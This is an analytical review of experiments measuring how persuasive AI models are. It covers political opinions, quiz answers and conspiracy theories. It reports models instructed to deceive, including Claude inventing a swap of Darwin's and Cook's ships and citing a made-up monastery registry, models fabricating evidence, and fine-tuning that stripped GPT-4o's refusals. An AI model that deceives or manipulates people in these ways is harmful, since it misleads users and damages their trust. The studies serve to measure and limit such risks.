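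To validate the automated fact-checker, the researchers hired two professional fact-checkers to assess 198 messages. The automated scores correlated at 0.84 with the average of the professionals' scores. The professionals' scores correlated with each other at only 0.67, so the automated checker was about as reliable as one could ask on this sample. However, all 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o. A high correlation also shows only that the checker ranked messages much as the professionals did. A checker that scored every message ten points too low would have the same correlation, so comparisons between models are more trustworthy than the absolute figures.

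The average accuracy score was 77 out of 100, and 19% of claims counted as inaccurate. Among the open models with identical post-training, the share of accurate claims rose from 40% for the smallest model to 74% for the largest. Each tenfold increase in compute raised that share by about 5 percentage points.

Developers' models did not follow this pattern. In the second experiment, 70% of GPT-4.5's claims were accurate, compared with 80% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and 83% for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years before GPT-4.5. The far smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 71%. In the third experiment, a few weeks later, GPT-4.5 scored 81% and the same GPT-4o scored 89%. Both scores rose by about ten points although neither model had changed, so the absolute figures are unstable. The gap between the two models was much steadier, with GPT-4.5 trailing by 10 points in the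 second experiment and 8 in the third. GPT-3.5 was tested only in the second experiment, so its surprising lead rests on a single comparison.

The next table compares how each change in size, training or instructions affected persuasion and accuracy.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute, same post-training | +1.8 points | +5 points |
| Imitating successful conversations, open models | +0.3 points (may be chance) | +5 points |
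| Reward model, open models | +2.3 points | −2 points |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | +3.2 points | −13 points |
| Information prompt, March 2025 GPT-4o | +3.5 points | −16 points |

In the first row, larger open models were both more persuasive and more accurate, so the study does not support the idea that models become less truthful persuaders simply by growing. Persuasion and accuracy moved in opposite directions in the last three rows. This tradeoff came from particular ways of training and instructing the models, including OpenAI's ordinary product updates.

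The effects also add up. The researchers used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations with the combinations of model, prompt, training and personalisation predicted to be most persuasive. Those conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed with the position. They contained 22.5 claims on average, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

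### Whether the false claims did the persuading

Models may have become more persuasive because they said more false things, or the falsehoods may have been a side effect of making more claims. The researchers tested this in two ways.

In the first test, about 2,800 people talked to Llama 3.1 405B. The model had the information prompt for a third of them, and for the rest it had a prompt to act as an unscrupulous canvasser, which encouraged it to fabricate evidence whenever that would persuade better than the truth. Both prompts asked for evidence, but only the second encouraged the model to make it up. Anthropic's study of written arguments lacked this comparison.

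Inviting the model to lie did not make it more persuasive. The effect was 0.73 points smaller than with the ordinary information prompt (95% interval for the difference, −1.74 to 0.28). That seems to rule out any sizeable benefit, but the test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, from about 25% to 27%. Conversations under the information prompt averaged about nine claims in that experiment, so that is roughly one additional inaccurate claim for every four conversations. A model that lied much more often, or invented more striking evidence, might have had a different effect.

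The second test used all the conditions in the study. For each one, the researchers related the average change in opinion to the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones. In the third experiment, the result was approximately

change in opinion = constant + 0.31 × (all claims) − 0.30 × (inaccurate claims)

An additional accurate claim was associated with a gain of 0.31 points. An additional inaccurate claim adds to both the count of all claims and the count of inaccurate ones, so it was associated with a gain of about 0.01 points (0.31 − 0.30). Hackenburg and colleagues reported only that the coefficient for inaccurate claims was never significantly positive. It was significantly negative in two of the four sets of conversations they analysed, including this one.

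These results do not establish that people can tell true claims from false ones. The researchers varied models and prompts, not the truth of individual claims, and a model that makes many errors may also argue badly in other ways. Grok-3 made many inaccurate claims and had a modest effect, so it could account for much of the result in the third experiment. Among the open models, the smallest were both the least accurate and the least persuasive. Still, neither test found any sign that false claims made the models more persuasive, and together the tests make it more likely that the inaccuracy was a by-product.

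AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* offers a possible reason. As a model makes more claims, it may run out of facts it can state reliably and use weaker material. If so, errors should be most common where a model has few true facts that support its side. One finding from a companion study in *Nature* may fit this explanation. According to the abstract in *AI political persuasion papers in Nature+Science*, models in three countries made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-wing candidates. But biases in the models' training text, or in the sources used to check their claims, could produce the same pattern.

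### False claims in support of opinions

Most of the 707 positions were opinions about policy, so the study provides evidence about false claims made within arguments, but not about arguments for false conclusions. It cannot be used to calculate a truth advantage for any model, because no model argued for a correct answer in some conversations and an incorrect one in others.

This limits what the two tests imply for deceptive persuasion. Both sides of a disputed policy usually have plenty of true facts, so a persuader loses little by sticking to them. Someone arguing for a false answer has fewer true facts and, if AISI's explanation is right, would run out of them sooner. Inventing facts could then help much more. The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues suggest this, since GPT-4o's persuasive effect fell by about two thirds when it had to argue for the theories accurately.

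The results on size are easier to apply to false positions, since a model that argues better about policy should also argue better for a wrong answer. But the larger open models also had a better command of the facts, which probably helps a persuader more when it is defending the truth. Whether larger models increase or reduce the advantage of arguing for the truth depends on which of these gains is larger, and an experiment on opinions cannot measure that.

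## Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 against paid human persuaders in a quiz

In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and people with a cash bonus at stake argued for the right answer to some quiz questions and the wrong answer to others. Claude led more people to wrong answers, and more to right answers, than the human persuaders did.

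The team posted the paper in May 2025 and revised it in 2026 with a new title and a new first author, Liu. The revision adds a second experiment, with DeepSeek v3, and a test of question difficulty that a reviewer had suggested. In the 2025 abstract, the team concluded that AI already persuades better than people with a financial stake in the result. They narrowed that claim in the 2026 abstract, adding that the advantage depends on the model and on whether the model is arguing for the right answer, and that it fades over repeated questions.

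### Roles, payments and questions

The first experiment took place on 10 February 2025 with 1,242 Americans from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers randomly assigned 354 of them to be persuaders and 888 to be quiz takers. Of the quiz takers, 354 chatted with a human persuader, 354 with Claude, and 180 took the quiz alone as a control group.

Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers, drawn from three sets of 18. Trivia questions asked whether a statement was true or false, such as that Darwin's ship was called the Beagle. "Illusion" questions paired the right answer with an invented one. For example, one asked whether the Incas or the fictional "Shiamesh" people lacked a written language. Forecasting questions asked about events two weeks away, such as whether New York would be warmer than on the day of the quiz.

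For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful, but they didn't know which. Persuaders saw the right answers to trivia and illusion questions. For forecasting questions, they saw how the figure being forecast had moved over the previous two weeks. Each pair had two to three minutes per question, and both partners had to send at least two messages.

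Everyone received £5 for about half an hour's work. The 50 most persuasive human persuaders earned another £10, as did the 50 most accurate quiz takers who had a partner and the 25 most accurate who worked alone. Persuaders therefore had about a one-in-seven chance of tripling their pay, which gave them a reason to try, but they weren't necessarily skilled at persuasion.

Claude's instructions described a role-playing game to which the partner had consented. They allowed Claude to lie, barred it from revealing which side it was on, and called for short, casual messages with the occasional typo. Under these instructions, Claude misled people despite its safety training. In one quiz, it had to steer the quiz taker away from the correct answer, that Darwin sailed on the Beagle. Claude swapped Darwin's ship with Captain Cook's, writing that Darwin had sailed on the Endeavour and Cook on the Beagle,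 and claimed to remember this from a history of science class. A human persuader with the same assignment said that the ship was the Terrier, named after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog.

### Compliance and accuracy

The table gives the results for all three kinds of question. People in the control group, who worked alone, got 70.2% right.

| Persuader | Argued for | Compliance | Accuracy | Change from control |
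|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Right answer | 88.61% | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| Humans | Right answer | 85.13% | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Wrong answer | 45.67% | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
| Humans | Wrong answer | 35.36% | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

People complied with Claude more often than with the human persuaders, by 10.3 percentage points when arguing for wrong answers and 3.5 points when arguing for right ones. Both differences are statistically significant. People still rejected Claude's wrong answers more often than they accepted them.

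Quiz takers complied more often with truthful persuaders than with deceptive ones, by 43 points for Claude and 50 for the humans. But the humans lowered accuracy when deceptive as much as they raised it when truthful. Claude lowered it by 2.9 points more than it raised it, a difference that could easily be chance because the margin of error is roughly 7 points. Nearly all of the gap in compliance therefore came from what quiz takers already knew.

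Deceptive advice also had more answers it could change than truthful advice did, because about 70 of every hundred answers would have been right without any advice and 30 wrong. Truthful advice from Claude corrected a net 12.2 of the 30 wrong answers (41%), and its deceptive advice spoiled a net 15.1 of the 70 right ones (22%). The human persuaders corrected 26% and spoiled 11%. People were therefore easier to persuade when they were wrong, presumably because many of them were guessing.

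### Why truthful compliance exceeds accuracy

A quiz taker who follows truthful advice on a trivia question answers correctly, so truthful compliance and accuracy should be equal on those questions. Across the whole quiz, truthful compliance was higher than accuracy by 6.2 points for Claude and 7.1 points for the human persuaders.

Much of the gap comes from the forecasting questions, whose answers nobody knew when people took the quiz. The researchers counted quiz takers as complying with truthful persuasion if they predicted that the recent trend would continue, but as accurate only if their forecast came true. Four of the 18 trends reversed, so people who followed a "truthful" persuader on those questions were counted as compliant but inaccurate.

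A third of the questions were forecasts. If people followed the trend equally often on all of them, the reversals would explain about 4 points of each gap. The rest may come from unanswered questions that the researchers scored as wrong. When human persuaders argued for the wrong answer on trivia and illusion questions, 28.2% of answers matched it. That should leave 71.8% correct, but the paper reports an accuracy of 68.5%.

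Compliance on trivia and illusion questions avoids both problems. On these questions, Claude led people to the wrong answer 40.0% of the time, compared with 28.2% for the human persuaders, and to the right answer 94.0% of the time, compared with 89.8%. Claude's leads of 11.8 and 4.3 percentage points are slightly larger than with the forecasts included.

### Whether the larger deceptive lead reflects a ceiling

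Claude's lead over the human persuaders, in percentage points, was three times as large for wrong answers as for right ones. This could mean that Claude is especially good at deception, but it could also be because the humans were harder to beat when they argued for the truth. They already won 85% compliance there, so Claude could have beaten them by at most 15 points, compared with 65 points when they argued for falsehoods.

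Odds ratios make the two leads easier to compare. The odds of compliance are the share of people who comply divided by the share who do not. For truthful persuasion, the odds were 7.8 (88.61/11.39) with Claude and 5.7 (85.13/14.87) with a human, a ratio of 1.36. For deceptive persuasion, they were 0.84 with Claude and 0.55 with a human, a ratio of 1.54.

On this scale the two leads are similar, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Without the forecasts, the truthful lead becomes the larger one, at 1.80 against 1.69.

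The test the reviewer suggested supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues took the 42 questions that between 10% and 90% of the control group had answered correctly, and fitted a model that allowed for differences between people and between questions. The odds that a participant complied with Claude were 1.54 times the odds for a human persuader when the persuader argued for the right answer, and 1.64 times when it argued for a wrong one. Claude's advantage did not vary detectably with question difficulty.

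The simple averages for those 42 questions fit the ceiling explanation less well. Claude's truthful lead fell to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically significant, while its deceptive lead was still 9.7 points. Dropping the easiest questions should have given Claude more room to pull ahead when truthful, but it added little room because the humans' truthful compliance fell only from 85.1% to 82.6%.

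Claude was probably more persuasive than the paid human persuaders whether it argued for right or wrong answers, with no special talent for deception. Still, quiz takers gave about seven more wrong answers per hundred when Claude tried to mislead them than when a human did.

### DeepSeek v3, without a human group of its own

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 559 more Americans. They paired 374 with DeepSeek v3 and had 185 take the quiz alone. They replaced the forecasts with six questions about personal finance and 12 about conspiracy theories. Half of the conspiracy claims were true (for example, that tobacco companies hid evidence that smoking is harmful) and half were false (for example, that a Hollywood studio staged the moon landings).

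The experiment had no human persuaders because of a lack of time, so Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first experiment, using only the trivia and illusion questions that both quizzes included. When arguing for wrong answers, DeepSeek had a compliance rate of 34.7%, significantly higher than the humans' 28.2%. For right answers, the rates were 91.9% for DeepSeek and 89.8% for the humans, a difference that could be due to chance.

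DeepSeek's lead over human persuaders was almost the same for wrong answers (odds ratio 1.35) as for right ones (1.29), but only the lead for wrong answers was statistically detectable. The ceiling is a problem here too, because an advantage of this size is harder to detect when nine people in ten already comply. A more serious weakness is that DeepSeek's experiment had no human persuaders, so the comparison relies on those from the first experiment, whose participants may have been easier or harder to persuade.

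DeepSeek's effect on accuracy was measured against a proper control group, who took the second quiz alone and got 75.3% right. Truthful persuasion raised accuracy to 83.6%, and deceptive persuasion lowered it to 57.8%. The loss of 17.5 points is a little larger than Claude's, and the gain of 8.3 points is clearly smaller. The new questions may account for some of these differences. When DeepSeek argued for the right answer, people did much better on trivia and illusion questions than on finance and conspiracy questions, where their accuracy must have been only around 70% to produce the overall 83.6%.

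On the questions that both quizzes shared, participants complied with Claude more often than with DeepSeek, 67.2% to 62.6%. The difference was not significant for right or wrong answers considered separately, though the 5-point gap for wrong answers came close. This comparison is weak evidence about whether models get better at deceptive persuasion as they become more capable, because the two models came from different companies and the researchers did not test an older or smaller version of either. The experiments do show that by early 2025, one commercial model could mislead ordinary people more effectively than other ordinary people could.

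### How often advice must be true to do no harm

In practice, an adviser is rarely right every time or wrong every time. Liu and colleagues do not calculate how often one would have to argue for the right answer to do no net harm, but their accuracy figures make it possible to work this out. Suppose truthful advice raises accuracy by G points, deceptive advice lowers it by L points, and a share t of the advice is truthful. The gains and losses cancel when

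t × G = (1 − t) × L, which gives t = L / (G + L)

For Claude, that is 15.1 / (12.2 + 15.1), or about 55%. Across 100 questions, 55 pieces of truthful advice would add about 6.7 right answers, and 45 pieces of deceptive advice would remove about 6.8.

| Adviser | Gain when truthful | Loss when deceptive | Break-even share of truthful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 7.8 points | 7.8 points | 50% |
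| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2 points | 15.1 points | 55% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 8.3 points | 17.5 points | 68% |

The margins of error are wide, roughly 12 points either way for Claude, 13 for DeepSeek and 21 for the humans. Only DeepSeek's figure is clearly above half. It is also the least comparable of the three, because DeepSeek's quiz had different questions and its control group did better without a persuader, which left less room for truthful advice to help.

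The results depend on which questions are included. When Liu and colleagues dropped the 12 questions that more than 90% of the control group had answered correctly, Claude's truthful gain rose to 15.3 points and its deceptive loss fell to 10.9, which lowers the break-even share to 42%. If the researchers did score unanswered questions as wrong, and people working alone left fewer blank, all the figures in the table are also somewhat too high.

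The calculation also assumes that people trust an adviser equally no matter how often it is right. In the experiment, about half of the advice was deceptive, and quiz takers had been warned that the advice might not help. An assistant that is right nine times in ten would probably earn more trust, so each of its errors would do more damage than these figures imply.

With the truthful and deceptive assignments weighted equally, people with a human partner and people working alone both got 70.2% of answers right, while people who spent half an hour with Claude got about 68.8%. Yet the people with Claude were the most confident in their answers, averaging 78.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 75.3 for those with a human partner and 66.5 for those working alone.

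### Confident wording

Liu and colleagues suggest that the models won because they sounded more certain. They counted words from published lists and found that human persuaders used hedges such as "maybe" and "probably" about 40% more often than the models did, while the models more often used words such as "absolutely" and "completely". A third category, which included "very" and "really", showed no consistent pattern.

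This analysis was exploratory, and nobody varied the wording while keeping the argument the same. The models' messages also differed from the humans' in other ways. To convince someone that Luther was the reformer's first name, one human persuader just said it was true, while Claude cited an invented registry from an Augustinian monastery in Erfurt. That citation may have mattered more than the tone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) traced AI models' lead over more skilled human persuaders to the amount of information the models supplied.

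### Declining compliance over ten questions

Claude's overall compliance rate was about 13 points above the humans' on the first question, then fell by about 1 point per question. DeepSeek started about 7 points above the humans in the first experiment and lost 0.8 points per question, so its lead was gone by the tenth question. The human persuaders' compliance rate stayed flat.

Nearly all of the decline was in deceptive persuasion. Claude's compliance rate for wrong answers fell by 1.58 points per question, from about 53% on the first question to about 39% on the tenth. The humans stayed at around 35%, so Claude's lead shrank from about 17 points to about 3. For right answers, Claude's rate fell by less than half a point per question, which could be due to chance. DeepSeek showed the same pattern.

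The researchers did not reveal any answers until the quiz was over, so quiz takers had to catch falsehoods themselves. Some questions made this easy, such as one that asked whether the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong or Lassie Armstrong. Liu and colleagues treated quiz takers as having recognised the deception if they stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer after a model had argued against it. These quiz takers were less willing to follow the model afterwards. Some of that difference may reflect knowledge rather than lost trust, since someone who knows enough to catch one falsehood is more likely to resist the next. But knowledge alone would not make compliance fall from question to question.

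Boredom with repetitive messages is a less likely cause. Claude's vocabulary was as varied at the end of the quiz as at the beginning, and the human persuaders began to repeat their own words faster than either model did.

It is harder to explain why people did not lose trust in human persuaders, who told just as many lies. About half of the people with a human partner thought they were talking to a machine, and their compliance did not decline either. Believing that the partner was an AI therefore does not seem to explain the difference, although this comparison involved few people. Liu and colleagues tentatively blame the models' style, reasoning that an emphatic claim backfires when the listener knows it is false. Compliance with the human persuaders also had less room to fall. Their deceptive advice lowered accuracy by only 7.8 points on average, so a 14-point fall in compliance like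 Claude's would have left their quiz takers making fewer errors than people working alone.

The decline seems to conflict with Jones and colleagues' finding that, without feedback, people kept trusting a model that was always wrong. The difficulty of the questions may explain the difference. Jones and colleagues used puzzles about physics, probability and logic, and a few factual questions. Ninety students answering alone got 47% right, slightly worse than tossing a coin. The quiz takers in Liu and colleagues' control group got 70% right, and more than 90% on the easiest dozen questions. People who know many of the answers can use them to test an adviser and grow wary when it is wrong. This protects them least on questions too hard for them to answer alone, where they most need advice.

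## Arguing for and against conspiracy theories, from GPT-4o to the models of 2026

Participants in the conspiracy experiments had less basis for judging the claims than the quiz takers, because the researchers admitted only people who were unsure whether a theory was true. In January 2026, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues reported three experiments in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. In July they added a fourth, with newer models, and changed the title to *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. The four experiments had 3,996 participants, all American adults.

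GPT-4o was about as good at talking people into a conspiracy theory as out of one. Three of the four newer models were more persuasive in both directions. The fourth, GPT-5.2, usually declined to argue for the theories.

Each participant described a conspiracy theory in their own words. A model reduced the description to one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75 went on to the conversation. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. Participants sent four or five messages on average and then rated the same sentence again.

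The average first rating in the first experiment was 55, so belief had about as much room to rise as to fall. This avoids the ceiling that made the quiz results hard to interpret. Every group had a persuader, so the persuasive effect is the change from each person's own earlier rating. Some of that change could come from politeness, though politeness should inflate changes in both directions about equally.

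The automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so arguing for one was usually deceptive and arguing against one was usually truthful. The exceptions include some open questions. For example, the researchers sorted the theories into 18 topics, one of which was the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. A model that makes someone more confident in that idea has not clearly deceived them.

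### GPT-4o with and without its safeguards

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, had fine-tuned to almost never refuse. The second used the standard version. When promoting a theory, the model was instructed to build the most compelling case it could, argue as a confident expert and invent evidence if that helped.

The version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The difference between arguing for and against was not statistically significant in either experiment. The margin of error on each difference is roughly 2.5 points, so GPT-4o may have been slightly more persuasive when arguing for the truth, but an advantage of more than about 4 points is unlikely.

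Even with OpenAI's safeguards, the standard model promoted conspiracy theories about as readily as the one FAR.AI had altered, and its effect was not detectably smaller.

The missing truth advantage may be due to the participants as much as to GPT-4o. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the advantage almost disappeared when people were unsure of their first answer, and Costello and colleagues chose only people who were unsure. Someone who firmly rejects a theory might be much harder to convert than these participants.

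The averages also don't show how the shifts were distributed. In the first experiment, 16% of people shifted by 40 points or more when the model argued against a theory, compared with 8% when it argued for one. Small shifts were more common when the model argued for a theory. It persuaded more people that way, but often only that there might be some truth to the theory. The fourth experiment showed the same pattern.

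In the first experiment, hearing a case for one conspiracy theory also made people somewhat more inclined to believe others, and hearing a case against one made them less inclined to.

### Corrections

Everyone who had heard a case for a theory received a correction before leaving. The researchers first told them that the model might have used false or fabricated information. A new instance of GPT-4o with the full transcript then rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 17.7 points in the first experiment and by 14.6 in the second, and ended below where it had started.

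People may have rejected everything the first model told them once they learned that it might have lied. The fourth experiment makes that less likely, because the researchers also gave the correction to people whom a model had argued out of a theory, and those people did not go back to believing it.

Few people misled by a chatbot would get a correction this good. Participants got it within minutes, from a source that had both the first model's instructions and a record of what it had told them. The experiments also can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers corrected all of them right away.

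### Promoting a theory with accurate claims only

In the third experiment, the researchers no longer allowed standard GPT-4o to invent evidence and required it to use accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect dropped to 4.55 points when it promoted conspiracy theories but barely changed when it argued against them.

Two things contributed to the drop. In 14.8% of the conversations in which GPT-4o had instructions to promote a theory, it did not do so. Often it began to set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations. For the overall average to be 4.55, the effect in the remaining 85.2% must have been about 7.8 points:

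0.852 × 7.8 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.5

Weaker persuasion therefore accounts for a little more than half of the drop from 11.9 to 4.55 points, and the model switching sides accounts for the rest. When GPT-4o did argue for a theory using accurate claims, it kept about two thirds of its usual effect, much more than the overall drop suggests.

Even that comparison may make the accurate arguments look more persuasive than they were, because GPT-4o probably refused to argue for the theories with the fewest facts in their favour, leaving the easier ones in the sample. To allow for this, the researchers worked out which of the people assigned to hear a case against their theory would have heard one for it if the instructions had been reversed. Among matched conversations, arguing for a theory moved people 3.1 points less than arguing against one (95% interval 0.1 to 6.1). This truth advantage is small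 and barely significant, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

The new instruction told GPT-4o to be both accurate and persuasive, which may also have made its tone more cautious. The experiment cannot separate the effects of removing invented evidence and sounding less confident.

### How true statements misled people

Even when GPT-4o had permission to make things up, most of what it said was accurate. The researchers counted a claim as false if an automated checker with web access scored it below 40 out of 100. In the version without safeguards, 26.5% of the claims supporting conspiracy theories were false, compared with 11.8% of the claims against them. In the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. Under the accuracy instruction, belief rose by 5.1 points in the most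 accurate quarter.

Costello and colleagues attribute this to selective emphasis, missing context, and true claims placed side by side so that they suggest a false conclusion. The assassination of President Kennedy, one of the most common topics, shows how easily this can happen. In 1979 a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that Kennedy was probably killed as the result of a conspiracy. A persuader can truthfully cite that conclusion but leave out that it relied heavily on a sound recording, and that a scientific panel later rejected the committee's reading of the recording. A checker that scores one claim at a time would miss the omission.

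Models can also mislead with true facts by changing their order and wording, without leaving any out. *JANUS* tested 12 model configurations by having them summarise six true facts for someone facing a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. Three of the facts favoured the decision and three did not. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one for an institution with a goal, such as raising enrolment. The goal hardly affected which facts the models included, but it led them to put the favourable facts earlier and soften the others, as someone might by describing a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900".

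Larger models did not consistently slant the facts more. Llama 3.1 8B distorted them more than Llama 3.1 70B, while Qwen3 8B distorted them slightly less than Qwen3 32B. *JANUS* measured only the text, so we don't know how much these summaries would have changed readers' views. A summary of six supplied facts also leaves little room for omission. Omission probably matters much more when a model promotes a conspiracy theory, because it can choose from everything it knows.

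### Four newer models

In the fourth experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,272 people to Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2, all with their developers' normal safeguards. Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro during the experiment. The researchers again gave the models permission to invent evidence. The table compares GPT-4o with the three models that usually followed the instruction to promote conspiracy theories.

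| Persuader | Rise in belief, arguing for | Fall in belief, arguing against | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | −1.5 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | +1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | −6.1 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | −2.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | +9.2 |

Claude was better at promoting the theories than at refuting them, while Gemini was better at refuting them. Both differences are slightly larger than chance would normally produce, but they come from only about 160 people per model in each direction. Across the three models, the average effect was 20.1 points when arguing for the theories and 20.3 points when arguing against them.

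Costello and colleagues describe these results as broadly similar to those of standard GPT-4o. The pattern is similar, since the models had large effects in both directions and no consistent advantage when arguing for the truth. The sizes of the effects are less similar. Claude raised belief nearly twice as much as GPT-4o had, and the gaps between GPT-4o and both Claude and Grok are well outside the margin of error. Gemini's lead over GPT-4o when promoting theories is small enough that it could be chance.

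Better models may explain the larger effects, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to GPT-4o or the newer models. They recruited the participants separately, and those in the fourth experiment were about 47 on average, compared with 59 in the second. Age probably matters little, because the researchers found no reliable link between age and how much people changed their minds. The later participants had also written a mock social media post about their theory before the conversation, which may have made them think about it differently. They may also have had different attitudes to AI, which did predict how much people changed their minds.

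Conversations with the newer models were also longer, with a median of 9.6 minutes, up from 5.7 with GPT-4o. The newer models wrote about 2,580 words per conversation and GPT-4o about 1,250. Participants wrote about 120 words in every experiment, so the difference comes more from the models than from the study designs. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that models which supply more information tend to persuade more. Telling GPT-4o to write twice as much might have closed part of the gap, but nobody tested this.

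If the newer models really were more persuasive, they were better both at misleading people and at correcting them. The three models' average effect was about 8 points larger than standard GPT-4o's when they argued for false theories, and about 7 points larger when they argued against them.

### More false claims without more persuasion

When the three models promoted a theory, 40.7% of Claude's supporting claims were false, compared with 82.1% of Grok's and 88.6% of Gemini's. Yet Claude had the largest effect on belief and Gemini the smallest.

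Three models are too few to establish that lying less makes a model more persuasive, and these three differ in many other ways. The count of false claims also includes statements of the theory itself, so a model that repeats the theory bluntly will have a higher share of false claims than one that hints at it. The figures do rule out a simple rule that a model's persuasiveness rises with the share of its claims that are false. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found that permission to fabricate evidence did not increase persuasion on political opinions.

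In the third experiment, GPT-4o lost about a third of its effect when it had to argue accurately. That seems to conflict with this result, but both make sense if a persuader needs a few made-up claims where the true evidence runs out and gains little from adding more. Costello and colleagues suggest that claims persuade when they look like facts, because people can't check them during the conversation. People also had trouble spotting inaccurate claims in political conversations.

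### Willingness and ability

GPT-5.2 behaved quite differently from the other models. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. Among the people it was told to convince, belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.0 points.

The result is good news about GPT-5.2's safeguards, but it is almost no evidence about how well the model can deceive, because a modest change in assumptions greatly changes the estimate. Suppose that refusals did not change belief and that GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 25 points whenever it argued against a theory, about as much as Gemini did. Its few attempts to promote a theory must then have raised belief by about 8 points to produce the average of −14.0. If it lowered belief by 30 points when arguing against a theory, its attempts to promote one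 must have raised belief by about 22 points, close to Claude's figure.

Attempt rates also explain part of the differences between the other models. Claude argued for the assigned theory in 97% of conversations, Grok in 94% and Gemini in 88%. If the remaining conversations had no effect, counting only attempts reduces Claude's lead over Gemini from 7.1 points to about 5.6. If they lowered belief as much as GPT-4o's did in the third experiment, the lead falls to about 4 points.

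Costello and colleagues measured persuasion attempts with the Attempt-to-Persuade Evaluation, which several of them had developed with FAR.AI. Kowal and colleagues used it to test 12 models on 600 topics, from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and incitement to serious crimes. The model under test tries to persuade a simulated user, played by another model, who starts out disagreeing. A third model judges whether each message is an attempt at persuasion, and it agreed with human readers 84% of the time. No real person takes part in the conversations, so researchers can test topics on which it would be unethical to persuade people.

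Safeguards against helping with crimes did not always extend to persuasion. GPT-4o refused all 100 requests for direct help with the most harmful acts, such as violence and human trafficking, but tried to persuade the simulated user on 59 of the same topics. After fine-tuning removed its safeguards, it refused between 0 and 2% of the time on those topics. Someone with access to fine-tuning may therefore be able to raise a model's attempt rate, even if it was low when the developer released the model.

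Later tests show no steady relation between a model's capability and its willingness to attempt persuasion. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 4 Opus attempted persuasion about 30% of the time on the most harmful topics. After FAR.AI disclosed its findings to the developers, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer attempts, according to FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. By February 2026, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found rates near zero for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion on nearly every topic, up from 35% of the same topics for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

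Gemini 3 Pro's rate also depended on how much reasoning it was set to do before answering. It was about 90% with little reasoning and about 25% with a lot. The amount of reasoning did not affect the rate for GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5.

A model that refuses to incite violence may still promote falsehoods. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15 to 20% of requests on conspiracy theories and on undermining human control of AI. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, which tested their successors, GPT-5.2 seldom promoted a theory, while Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always did. The two tests used different topics and prompts, which may explain part of the change from the earlier models.

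*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) found that more frequent manipulation was not consistently more successful either. Its nine studies tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. With some participants, the model had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics; with others, it had a hidden goal but no such instructions. The researchers counted how often the tactics appeared and measured changes in what people believed and did.

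Google's own safety report on Gemini 3 Pro likewise found that the model manipulated more often than its predecessors but was not demonstrably better at it. Kowal and colleagues point out that the odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro. The error bars were so wide that the study could have missed a real improvement.

### What people said they would share

In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues also asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to rate how likely they would be to share it. Nobody published the posts. Five models scored each post for whether it supported or opposed the theory.

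Truthful persuasion had a clear advantage in changing what people would post. After a model argued against a theory, the share of people who would probably post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. When Claude or Grok argued for a theory, the share who would post in support rose by only 8.8 and 8.5 points respectively, and neither increase was quite statistically significant. Gemini's 4-point increase could easily be due to chance. Even Claude, which was better at promoting theories than at refuting them, had less effect on what people would post when it argued for theories than when it argued against them.

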